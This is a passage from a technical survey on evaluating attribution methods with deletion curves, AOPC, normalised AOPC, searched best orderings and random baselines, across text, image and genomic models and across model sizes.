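A second reference point supplies the missing scale. The best attainable ordering is the one with the smallest possible deletion area for a given model, text, output and removal operation. The share of the attainable gap that a method captures is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{random} - \text{method}}{\text{random} - \text{best}}.$$

The scaled gap is 0 at chance, 1 for the best ordering and negative for any ordering worse than chance. The formula also works for AOPC, where higher is better, because both differences change sign.

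In the additive four-token example, A adds 3 to the score and B adds 1. Removing the tokens in the order A, C, B, D gives the curve 4, 1, 1, 0, 0, with an area of 6. The random average is 10 and the best area is 5, so the share is $(10-6)/(10-5) = 0.8$. The method misses a fifth of the attainable gap because it removes C, which adds nothing, before B.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, wrote that a perturbation test should ideally include both a random order and a best order found by brute force. Brute force is rarely possible, since even 20 tokens have more than $10^{18}$ orderings. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use beam search instead:

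1. Start with an empty ordering.
2. Extend it with each remaining token in turn, run the model, and add the resulting score drop to a running total.
3. Keep the $B$ partial orderings with the highest totals, where $B$ is the beam size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every ordering kept, until the orderings contain all the tokens.

The best score the search finds may fall short of the true optimum but cannot exceed it. A weak search therefore makes the attainable gap look too small, which inflates the share of it that every method better than random selection appears to close.

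Zhou and Shah tried this with a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences averaging 19 words. They report AOPC over the full range of deletions, and the shares can be calculated from it.

| Method | AOPC | Share of the attainable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.327 | 0.21 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.75 |
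| LIME | 0.682 | 0.89 |
| Beam search, $B = 100$ | 0.740 | 1 |

LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the sentence, leaves little room for improvement here. With a beam size of 1, the search reached only 0.717, which would have raised LIME's share to 0.93. The search also optimised insertion and deletion together, so a search for deletion alone might score slightly above 0.740. The search was fast enough to be practical on such short texts, taking 4.4 seconds per sentence with 100 beams, compared with 4.8 seconds for LIME.

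These shares divide the mean gap by the mean attainable gap. This is safer than computing a share for each text and then averaging, because a text's attainable gap can be close to zero. In the four-token case where every token adds 1, for example, the share is 0/0. A report should give both means along with the share.

The best single ordering can also score lower than the best sets of tokens chosen separately at each size. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, search for a separate set at each size, and the smaller sets need not be contained in the larger ones. In the earlier example, C adds 1 on its own, and A and B add 4 but only together. The best sets of zero to three tokens score 0, 1, 4 and 5, for an insertion area of 10. The best single ordering, A, B, C, scores 0, 0, 4 and 5, for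 an area of 9. Using the separate sets as the reference would therefore make even a perfect ranking seem to fall short.

### Normalised AOPC

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that compare AOPC across models, some to show that a training technique makes a model easier to explain. They argue that such comparisons can mislead even when every attribution is correct.

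Their argument uses four toy models, each with four inputs and an output of 1 when all four are present. Two are linear, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Ranking the inputs by weight is correct for both, but it scores 0.75 on the first and 0.90 on the second, because the second relies on fewer inputs. The other two models add 0.7 for one pair of inputs and 0.3 for the other. One adds a pair's value when either input is present (OR), and the other adds it only when both are (AND).

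Edin and colleagues give the worst and best scores in the table. The random averages follow from the formula for the expected area.

| Toy model | Worst order | Random average | Best order | Random average after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, spread out | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Linear, concentrated | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.67 |

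The best possible order on the OR model scores lower than the worst possible order on the AND model. Normalised AOPC removes this difference by placing each score between the two limits for the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{worst}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{best}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{worst}}}.$$

The equation printed in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the lower one, as here.

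The limits are the scores of the best and worst orderings. The exact version of the method finds them by trying all $N!$ orderings of $N$ tokens, which Edin and colleagues did for texts of up to 12 tokens. Many orderings pass through the same sets of tokens, so $2^N$ model runs would be enough. That is 4,096 runs for 12 tokens, but the number doubles with every extra token.

For longer texts, they run Zhou and Shah's beam search twice, once for the highest total and once for the lowest. Each search needs on the order of $BN^2$ model runs, where $B$ is the beam size. To choose $B$, they start at 1 and double it until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. A beam size of 5 was enough on most datasets. At that size, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute and one of 512 tokens about ten minutes, using BERT (110 million parameters) on one A100 graphics processor.

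AG News needed a beam size of 1,000, although its texts are fairly short. Edin and colleagues suspect that some tokens in these texts affect the prediction only when removed together. A narrow beam would drop such a combination early, because the first removals appear to have no effect.

They applied the method to twelve classifiers and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the upper limit for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

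Normalisation often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues compared the model rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For highest-first deletion, the correlation was 0.93 on IMDB but only 0.25 on AG News. For lowest-first deletion, it was below 0.5 on two of the five datasets and 1.0 on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Edin and colleagues did not rerun the eleven earlier studies, so it is unclear how many of those studies' conclusions would change.

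The rankings of attribution methods within a model were much more stable, with agreement between 0.81 and 0.99 for highest-first deletion. As with the normalisation in the ICE study, scaling cannot change the ranking on a single text, but it can change the ranking of averages because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range between worst and best.

### Random or worst as the zero point

The chance level still varies between models on the normalised scale. It is 0.33 for the OR model, 0.50 for the linear models and 0.67 for the AND model (last column of the table). A normalised AOPC of 0.5 is therefore above chance for the OR model, at chance for the linear models and below chance for the AND model.

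This leaves some of the results of Edin and colleagues hard to interpret. On long Yelp reviews their best method was DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through every layer of the network. It scored 0.75 on a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. They conclude that the explanations are less faithful for RoBERTa, but they report no random ordering, so 0.44 could be above or below chance. If $c$ is the normalised score of the random average, then

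$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{NAOPC} - c}{1 - c}.$$

With $c = 0.33$, a score of 0.44 is a share of 0.16. With $c = 0.5$, it is −0.12.

With random selection as the zero point, positive shares are always better than chance and negative shares always worse, and there is no need to search for the worst order. However, the bottom of the scale is no longer fixed. The worst order has a share of −1 in the additive four-token case, −0.5 in the redundant case and −2 in the joint case, so negative shares are not comparable across models. A study that reports the worst, random and best scores lets readers compute either scale.

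### References that need no search

Another scale takes less computation because it assumes the best curve instead of searching for it. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, divide the area between the random curve and the method's curve by the area between the random curve and a flat line at the random curve's final value. That line represents an ideal method that removes all the evidence at the first step. They call the ratio RACU, for relative area between curves.

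Even a perfect order may fall short of the assumed ideal. In the additive four-token example, it has a RACU of only 62.5%, because no single deletion removes the whole score. Other orderings can exceed the ideal. In the later study of models fine-tuned on masked text, Madsen and colleagues report a RACU on film-review sentences of 187% for beam search and 171% for leave-one-out. Both methods first removed the words that supported the right answer, which pushed performance below its level on fully masked text. The ratio also becomes unstable if performance stays high when every token is masked, because the denominator is then close to zero.

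*Tracing the Evidence* rescales every curve to run between 0 and 1, without assuming an ideal. This removes differences in the overall size of the drop, but not differences in how tokens combine. For example, the redundant and joint four-token curves both run from 4 to 0, but after rescaling, the average height of the random curve is still twice as great in the redundant case as in the joint case.

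### Training a network to optimise the area

Beam search must be run again for every text. For image classifiers, Ra-NEM, a method by Møller and colleagues, instead trains a network to produce good rankings in a single pass. The network reads the classifier's internal activations and gives each pixel a score. Each training step picks a number $k$ at random, adds random noise to the scores, keeps the $k$ highest-scored pixels and replaces the others with zeros, noise or a blurred copy of the image. It then adjusts the scoring network to raise the classifier's probability for the original class. Because $k$ is equally likely to take any value, the average probability over many draws estimates the area under the insertion curve.

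Training took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier, with 10,000 images and one consumer graphics card. Each attribution then took about 0.004 seconds, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE, which runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of the image. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, averaged over 1,000 photographs.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradients |
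|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) | 0.397 | 0.396 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) | 0.332 | 0.158 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.456 | 0.325 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) | 0.313 | 0.296 |

NEMt is an earlier network of the same kind that does not optimise the area. On the first three classifiers, plain gradients scored 0.18 to 0.31 below Ra-NEM, so common methods can be far from the best attainable ranking. Their shortfall from that optimum is probably larger, because Ra-NEM does not reach it either. Ra-NEM ranked fifth on VGG16, and on ResNet50 it improved from 0.607 to 0.617 when the researchers drew eight values of $k$ per image instead of six.

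These figures cannot be turned into shares because the comparison has no row for random selection. Chance cannot be assumed to be zero either, because the test fills gaps with blur for insertion and with zeros for deletion, so the areas under the random insertion and deletion curves may differ. Møller and colleagues expect the method to suit text as well, since it hides each feature completely or not at all, but they have tested it only on images.

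### Orderings that exploit broken inputs

An ordering tuned to a metric may score well by finding damaged inputs that confuse the model, without finding the tokens that matter in the intact text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the score depends on damaged inputs. The paper wraps a classifier in a program that detects whether a text is intact, contains only the top-ranked tokens or lacks them. The program passes intact texts to the original classifier, so predictions on them stay the same, but it sets the confidence in the original class to zero for texts that lack the top tokens.

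On film reviews, removing the 10% of tokens that attention ranked highest lowered confidence by 0.18 without the wrapper and by 0.89 with it. Removing randomly chosen tokens lowered confidence by 0.01 without the wrapper and by 0.65 with it. This last drop is well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without a wrapper.

A random control on the same wrapped model would reveal this trick only if the wrapper reacted to gaps of any kind. If it reacted only to the gaps left by one attribution method, that method would easily beat random selection without being any more faithful. Ordinary classifiers have no such wrapper, but they may have similar accidental weaknesses, which a search over orderings could find.

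Zhou and Shah tested their searched orderings for this problem. On average, the classifier changed its decision after losing 25% of the words in the searched order, 28% in LIME's order and 72% in random order, although the search had not optimised for decision changes. The searched orderings also still outperformed other methods after the researchers shuffled them considerably with random noise. Both results are evidence against the orderings relying on a fragile trick, but both come from texts with deleted words, so they can't rule out a more general weakness.

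Zhou and Shah also ran a third test, which did not depend on deletion. They replaced the labels with random ones and planted words that revealed the new labels, so that a newly trained classifier had to use those words. Beam search, LIME and leave-one-out all ranked single planted words at the top every time. When whole sentences were planted in both classes, beam search found 67% of the words and LIME found 72%. When sentences were planted in only one class, beam search found 92% and LIME found 84%. Beam search therefore finds real evidence about as well as the best standard methods, even though its deletion scores are higher.

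Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on masked text, so such input was familiar. On film-review sentences, the area between the random curve and the searched curve was still 56.4, slightly more than the 51.6 for leave-one-out. Unfamiliar input is therefore not the only reason searched orderings score so well.

Exploitation would make the best reference too extreme, so every method's share of the gap would be too low. This doesn't change how methods rank on one text, but it can distort a comparison between a fragile model and a robust one.

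### Chance levels in genomic models

Some tests already have a known best score, so they need only a correction for chance. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) study models that decide whether a 512-letter window of DNA contains a binding site for a given transcription factor. A transcription factor is a protein that binds to DNA at a short pattern of letters called a motif. Researchers check how far the highest-scored stretch of letters overlaps the known motif.

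For a motif of length $L$ in a window of length $N$, the overlap expected by chance is

$$\pi = \frac{L}{N - L + 1}.$$

Across 268 proteins, motif lengths ranged from 6 to 21 letters and chance levels from 0.012 to 0.043, a 3.6-fold difference that does not depend on the model. Han and Kim correct an overlap $s$ with $(s-\pi)/(1-\pi)$, the same formula that converts a normalised AOPC into a share. When correcting their own results, they estimate the chance level $\pi$ from the actual motif positions because the windows are centred on binding sites.

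The study examined five proteins in detail. The last column compares deletion in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients with random deletion, in standard deviations. A positive value means that Integrated Gradients did better.

| Protein | Overlap with motif | Corrected overlap | Model's score on a fully masked window | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.555 | 0.596 | −0.13 |
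| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.479 | 0.060 | 1.39 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 2.32 |
| TBP | 0.013 | −0.042 | 0.187 | 1.19 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | −0.041 | 0.200 | 1.02 |

An earlier study had treated CTCF and MAX as successes, GATA1 as a partial failure and the other two as near-complete failures. Han and Kim conclude that GATA1 belongs with the successes and that the other two are no better than chance. The correction establishes the conclusion about the other two, but GATA1's success is already visible in the uncorrected overlaps, which come from newly trained models. The values also vary between training runs. Over five runs, the corrected overlap for GATA1 ranged from 0.271 to 0.491, so its lead over MAX is not secure.

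The deletion effect for CTCF is indistinguishable from zero, although its attributions match the motif best. The deletion test is probably the reason, because the mask itself seems to act as evidence for the class. With every letter masked, the model still gives a score of 0.596 and predicts a binding site. In Han and Kim's sample, the curve starts at 0.676, falls to 0.555 after 32 deletions and rises to 0.767 after 128 before ending at the fully masked score. Scaling cannot fix such a curve, because a search for the best ordering would exploit the same erratic responses.

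TBP and SP1 show the opposite pattern, with overlaps at chance but clear deletion effects. Their models seem to rely on the general mix of letters rather than the motif. For TBP, random sequences scored 0.983 on average, while real binding sites scored 0.745. The attributions may therefore reflect the model faithfully even though they don't match the biology.

For text, the first lesson is to run the model one extra time, on the fully emptied prompt, before plotting any curve. If the answer remains almost as probable, perhaps because the model knows it from training, the prompt contributes little that the curve could measure. The overlap formula applies to text only when attributions are tested against a single marked passage of evidence, and the length of that passage also varies between datasets. The chance level of a deletion curve has no such simple formula, so it has to be measured with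 random orderings on the same model and text.

### Different tokenizers

Deletion curves can also differ because models divide the same input into different tokens. HyenaDNA, one of the two models in Han and Kim's study, treats each DNA letter as a token. The other, DNABERT-2, merges common runs of letters into single tokens. Replacing a letter with a mask symbol breaks up these runs, so a 512-letter window grows from an average of 112 tokens to 186 after 50 replacements and 446 after 300. HyenaDNA's count stays at 513. The DNABERT-2 curve therefore reflects both the loss of evidence and a change in how the tokenizer splits the remaining letters.

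The same problem arises in text if a test edits the words and then tokenizes the result again. Replacing tokens after tokenization, or blocking attention to them, avoids it. But 10% of the tokens may cover different amounts of text for two models, because one may encode "Normandy" as one token and the other as three. It is fairer to add up the token scores within each word and remove the same number of whole words from both prompts.

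Perplexity depends on the tokenizer too, because it averages over output tokens. If two models give the same answer a total log-probability of −6, but one splits the answer into four tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 4.48 and 2.72. The share of the attainable gap removes this difference if the curves plot average log-probability, because the number of output tokens divides both the numerator and the denominator. The difference remains if the curves plot perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average.

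## How the random curve changes with model size

Two models from the same family usually share a tokenizer, so removing 10% of the tokens takes the same amount of text from both. Their random curves can still differ, because the larger model may make better use of the remaining text. In the few direct comparisons, random removal usually hurts the larger model less. But the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the units and the removal operation.

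### Raw and log perplexity

Suppose random removal raises a small model's perplexity from 20 to 40 and a larger model's from 8 to 16. Both perplexities double, so log-perplexity rises by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in each model, and the typical output token becomes half as probable. The raw increases are 20 and 8, which make the effect on the small model look two and a half times as large.

Small models start from a higher perplexity, so raw gaps make them look more fragile even when perplexity rises by the same proportion. Raw and log gaps can even rank models in opposite orders. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models on text with randomly shuffled tokens and compared the resulting perplexity with that on ordinary text. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had a perplexity of 23.24 on ordinary text and 42.73 on shuffled text. For the 3-billion-parameter version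 of Llama 3.2, the figures were 4.40 and 8.44. The raw gap is much larger for GPT-2, at 19.5 against 4.0, but the log gap is slightly larger for Llama, at 0.65 against 0.61.

Averaging raw perplexity over texts can also let a few very unpredictable texts dominate the result. Suppose nine texts have a perplexity of 10 and a tenth has 1,000. Random removal doubles the first nine to 20 and happens to lower the tenth to 900. The mean perplexity then falls from 109 to 108, as if removal had done no harm. The mean log perplexity, however, rises by 0.61, which corresponds to an 85% increase in the geometric mean perplexity.

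Equal log gaps can be different shares of the total possible increase in log perplexity for different models. If both models in the first example have a perplexity of 60 on the emptied prompt, log perplexity can rise by at most $\ln(60/20) = 1.10$ for the small model and $\ln(60/8) = 2.01$ for the larger one. A doubling of perplexity is therefore 63% of the possible increase for the small model and 34% for the larger one.

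Perplexity also depends on a model's training data. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) warns against directly comparing the perplexities of models trained on different data, and considers the comparison more reliable when the models share training data and vocabulary. Comparing models within a family is therefore safer than comparing models from different families, such as GPT-2 and Llama.

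### Six models in three families

*Jacobian Scopes* includes one of the few deletion tests that report a random baseline for two sizes of the same model. The test covers Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 3B) and Gemma 3 (1B and 4B), with 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains story passages chosen so that people need the whole passage to guess the last word. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from TED talks, each followed by its English translation, and the model predicts the last word of the translation.

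The evaluation zeroes the embeddings of the 5, 10 and 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest, then measures how far the log-probability of the correct last token falls. Using the correct token instead of each model's own prediction gives every model the same target, which makes results easier to compare across model sizes.

The paper combines the three drops into an AOPC and reports it as a negative number. The table gives the size of the drop for random tokens, without the minus sign.

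| Family | Dataset | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | LAMBADA | 0.26 | 0.23 | −12% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | IWSLT2017 | 0.30 | 0.19 | −37% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 3B | LAMBADA | 0.35 | 0.29 | −17% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 3B | IWSLT2017 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −20% |
| Gemma 3, 1B and 4B | LAMBADA | 0.42 | 0.29 | −31% |
| Gemma 3, 1B and 4B | IWSLT2017 | 0.41 | 0.18 | −56% |

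Random removal did less damage to the larger model in all six pairs. The standard errors are about 0.01, so five of the differences are well beyond sampling noise. The difference for Llama on LAMBADA is about two standard errors, and with rounding it could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04.

The random curve depends on model family as much as on size. Among the three smaller models, the drop on LAMBADA ranges from 0.26 to 0.42, which is a wider spread than the change with size within any of the three families. On the translations, the three larger models have nearly the same drop, from 0.18 to 0.20.

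### What the scores mean in perplexity

For a single target token, a log-probability drop of $\Delta$ multiplies the perplexity by $e^{\Delta}$. Converting the scores in the table requires knowing whether they are averages. The formula in *Jacobian Scopes* is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\,(k_{i+1} - k_i)\left(\Delta_{k_i} + \Delta_{k_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $k$ runs over 5, 10 and 20%. This is the area under the line joining the three drops. With $k$ written as a fraction, the area covers a range of 0.15, and dividing by 0.15 would turn it into an average drop. The formula doesn't include that division, although the paper's caption describes the scores as averaged.

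If the scores are averages, random removal multiplied perplexity on LAMBADA by $e^{0.26} = 1.30$ for the smaller Llama model and by 1.26 for the larger one. If they are areas, the average drops are 1.73 and 1.53, and random removal multiplied perplexity by 5.7 and 4.6.

The scores are more plausibly averages than areas. The best method on the smaller Qwen model scored 1.86 on LAMBADA. If that were an area, the log-probability of the right word would have dropped by 12.4 on average. A uniform guess among Qwen's roughly 150,000 vocabulary entries has a log-probability of −11.9, so even if the model had started out certain of the right word, the removals would have left that word less probable than a uniform guess. This can happen if the model becomes confident of something else, but it would be surprising as an average over 1,000 passages.

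The missing division would change every score by the same factor, so it does not affect comparisons between models. With or without it, the drop at 10% gets half of the total weight, the drop at 20% a third and the drop at 5% a sixth. Because the evaluation averages log-probabilities, the converted figures describe a typical passage rather than the mean perplexity.

### Beating chance by more or by less

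The methods in the test include three new ones, the Scopes. Each scores token $t$ by

$$\left\lVert v^{\top} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert,$$

where $x_t$ is the token's embedding, $y$ is the final internal state from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, and $v$ is a direction in the space of such states. The score is how far a tiny change to the token can push the state in that direction.

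Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the score of the target word. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step most changes the whole probability distribution. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$, because lengthening $y$ makes the model more confident without changing the order of its predictions. The other two methods are Integrated Gradients and input times gradient.

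The next table compares the best method with random removal. In each cell, the figure for the smaller model comes first.

| Family and dataset | Best method's drop | Difference from random | Ratio to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, LAMBADA | 1.32 → 1.17 | 1.06 → 0.94 | 5.1 → 5.1 |
| Llama 3.2, IWSLT2017 | 1.09 → 0.80 | 0.79 → 0.61 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5, LAMBADA | 1.86 → 1.55 | 1.51 → 1.26 | 5.3 → 5.3 |
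| Qwen2.5, IWSLT2017 | 1.38 → 1.20 | 1.13 → 1.00 | 5.5 → 6.0 |
| Gemma 3, LAMBADA | 1.67 → 1.81 | 1.25 → 1.52 | 4.0 → 6.2 |
| Gemma 3, IWSLT2017 | 1.39 → 1.34 | 0.98 → 1.16 | 3.4 → 7.4 |

For Llama and Qwen, the difference from random is smaller in the larger model, while the ratio stays the same or grows. Depending on the measure, someone could therefore use the same four pairs to report that attributions beat chance by less in larger models or by at least as much. For Gemma, both measures grow.

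For most purposes, the difference between the method's drop and the random drop is a safer measure than their ratio. It measures how much more log-probability the model loses when the method picks the tokens, and it remains stable when the random drop is close to zero. On the larger Gemma model, for example, a random drop of 0.17 instead of 0.18 on the translations would raise the ratio from 7.4 to 7.9 but the difference only from 1.16 to 1.17. Neither measure shows how close the method came to the best attainable ordering, which may also change with model size.

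### Which method won

Fisher Scope or Temperature Scope had the best average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, although neither uses the target word. *Jacobian Scopes* suggests that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on. On the smaller Llama model, using 256 directions instead of one improved Fisher Scope only marginally and took 256 times as many backward passes.

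The paper tests these results with paired comparisons between the best Scope and the best older method. The Scope did significantly better in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 0.029 to 0.162. All ten p-values are at most 0.0004 and would survive a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests. The result for the smaller Qwen model on the translations was inconclusive (p = 0.12). Integrated Gradients did better by 0.145 for the larger Gemma model on the translations, with a 95% interval from 0.112 to 0.178.

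These tests compare attribution methods with each other, not with random removal. They compare the best of three Scopes with the best of only two older methods, both selected on the same passages used for the comparison. Semantic Scope is also the size of the target word's gradient, a long-established score. Counting it among the older methods would cut the Scopes' lead on LAMBADA from about 0.11 to 0.03 for both Gemma models, and from 0.05 to 0.01 for the larger Llama model. All of these margins are small compared with the differences from random, which range from 0.61 to 1.52.

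### Padding tokens instead of zeros

*Jacobian Scopes* repeats the test with a padding token in place of the zero vector. The table shows the results, again with the smaller model first.

| Family and dataset | Random | Best method | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, LAMBADA | 0.41 → 0.34 | 1.69 → 1.37 | 1.28 → 1.03 | 4.1 → 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2, IWSLT2017 | 0.36 → 0.29 | 1.53 → 1.05 | 1.17 → 0.76 | 4.3 → 3.6 |
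| Qwen2.5, LAMBADA | 0.51 → 0.54 | 2.34 → 2.24 | 1.83 → 1.70 | 4.6 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5, IWSLT2017 | 0.43 → 0.45 | 2.20 → 2.02 | 1.77 → 1.57 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
| Gemma 3, LAMBADA | 0.63 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.54 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.3 → 2.2 |
| Gemma 3, IWSLT2017 | 0.85 → 0.14 | 1.04 → 0.48 | 0.19 → 0.34 | 1.2 → 3.4 |

The random drop now shrinks with size in only four of the six pairs. In the two Qwen pairs it grows by 0.02 and 0.03, which is within the noise. The ratio now falls with size for Llama and Qwen, slightly in one pair and clearly in the other three.

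Part of the explanation for Qwen may be its padding token. The paper avoids start and end markers as fillers because models may give them unusually heavy attention, but Qwen's padding token also marks the end of a document. Scattering it through a passage could therefore do damage that a larger model handles no better than a small one.

The smaller Gemma model's results raise doubts about the test itself. With padding, all five attribution methods scored 0.80 or 0.81 on LAMBADA, and random removal scored 0.63. The same five methods gave noticeably different results with zero vectors. The padding tokens may have disrupted this model so badly that it hardly mattered which words they replaced. If so, the lower random score for the larger Gemma model, 0.25, shows that padding disrupts the larger model less, not that it depends less on individual words.

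### Why random removal might hurt less

A larger model may be better able to predict the last word from general knowledge and grammar, which would make every token in the prompt matter less. In the simplest version, all the effects shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between the drops for random and ranked removal stays the same. This closely fits the LAMBADA results with zero vectors for Llama, where both drops fell by 11 or 12%, and for Qwen, where both fell by 17%. It does not fit Gemma, where the random drop fell by 31% and the best method's drop rose by 8%.

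A larger model may also cope better with damaged text. This would shrink the part of each drop caused by damage, but not the part caused by lost evidence. If random and ranked removal damage the text equally, both drops would fall by the same amount, so their difference would stay the same and their ratio would rise. The ratio did rise in four pairs with zero vectors, but the difference changed by at least 0.12 in every pair. Better tolerance of damage therefore can't be the whole explanation unless the two kinds of removal damage the text unequally.

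Redundancy is another possibility, since a larger model may use more clues to the same word. Comparing the three removal shares could help test this. If the tokens' effects on the log-probability add up, removing 20% of tokens at random lowers it four times as much as removing 5%. If either of two tokens is enough to predict the word, removing 20% lowers it about sixteen times as much, because both tokens must be removed to have an effect. This pattern would be visible in the three separate drops, but not in the combined AOPC.

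The starting probability probably has the opposite effect, because a larger model that predicts the right word well can lose more probability than a small model that gives it little to begin with. If the larger models did start higher, random removal still did less damage to them.

### Eighteen models under word dropout

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested the widest range of sizes in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, using 18 models from nine families with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They deleted words at random from 1,000 sentences, at rates up to 50%, and measured how much each model's next-token probabilities changed using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap. They report one minus the divergence, which starts at 1 and falls as more words are deleted.

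On this measure, the curves are nearly identical across models. At a given rate of deletion, the standard deviation across models averages 2.0% of the mean. Differences between models explain 0.7% of the variance in how individual sentences responded to deletion. Taken at face value, this suggests that model size has little effect on the curve.

However, the curves nearly coincide partly because of the scale on which they are plotted. At a deletion rate of 10%, the average divergence in a group of these models was 0.17, so the curve was at 0.83. A spread of 2% of 0.83 is about 0.017, or a tenth of the divergence. When Tao and colleagues divided each model's divergence by its own saturation level, the spread rose to 5.7%. Models could therefore differ by 10 or 20% in divergence without the difference being obvious in the plotted curves.

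There is some sign of a size effect in their data. They fitted each curve with

$$1 - \mathrm{JS}(\varepsilon) = A e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1 - A),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of words deleted, $k$ the rate of decline and $A$ the total decline. Larger models had a smaller $A$, with a rank correlation of −0.66 (p = 0.01), so heavy deletion should leave more of their predictions intact. The fitted values of $A$ run from 0.53 to 0.75 and are partly extrapolations, since the divergence can never exceed 0.69 and the deletion rates stopped at 50%.

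The measure is also less sensitive than a deletion curve to changes in the probability of an unlikely correct word. If that probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the word's log-probability drops by 4.6, but the divergence hardly changes because the word was a small part of the distribution. So the results of Tao and colleagues and those of *Jacobian Scopes* are compatible, because random deletion could disturb the overall predictions of all these models similarly while lowering the probability of the correct word less in the larger ones.

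Random character changes, by contrast, disturbed the larger instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models more. With 10% of characters replaced, the divergence was 0.306 at 3B, 0.318 at 7B, 0.350 at 14B, 0.363 at 32B and 0.362 at 72B. Across all 18 models, the total decline under character noise had no clear relation to size. This is not a random deletion test, because a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens instead of removing it, but it is evidence against the idea that larger models tolerate every kind of damage better.

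### Damage without missing words

Tolerance of odd input is easiest to study when no evidence is missing. A tokenizer normally splits a word in only one of several possible ways. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) splits words at random, which keeps every letter in place but produces token sequences that were rare in the model's training. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, this lowered a 4B model's score by 21.1% and a 14B model's by 16.2%. Both models scored about the same with normal tokens, so different starting points don't distort the comparison. On another test, the drop shrank from 14.7% to 10.8% as model size increased.

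*TokSuite* (2025) found a smaller effect in a more controlled experiment. Its three models used the Llama 3.2 design and had 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on clean questions rose with size from 0.78 to 0.93, but the drop in accuracy under most kinds of altered text was nearly identical across the three models. Robustness improved with size only for noise, and only modestly. Together, the two studies suggest that larger models are somewhat more robust to damaged input, but not by enough to explain why the random drop shrinks by a third or a half.

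Jia and colleagues changed the order of the tokens rather than removing any. They tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 3.2 and five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 14B. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on reordered text than on ordinary text.

| Reordering | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered tokens before odd ones | 30.3% | 17.0% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
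| Shuffle by a fixed rule | 58.3% | 39.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

The gap narrows with model size when the reordering follows a rule and widens when it is random. The models had been trained on the reordered text, so the larger ones may have been better at learning the rule. A random shuffle has no rule to learn, so it is the closest of the three reorderings to random removal. The larger models lost proportionally more under it, possibly because they benefit more from word order. Because of the training on reordered text, these results are also weak evidence about a model given damaged text for the first time.

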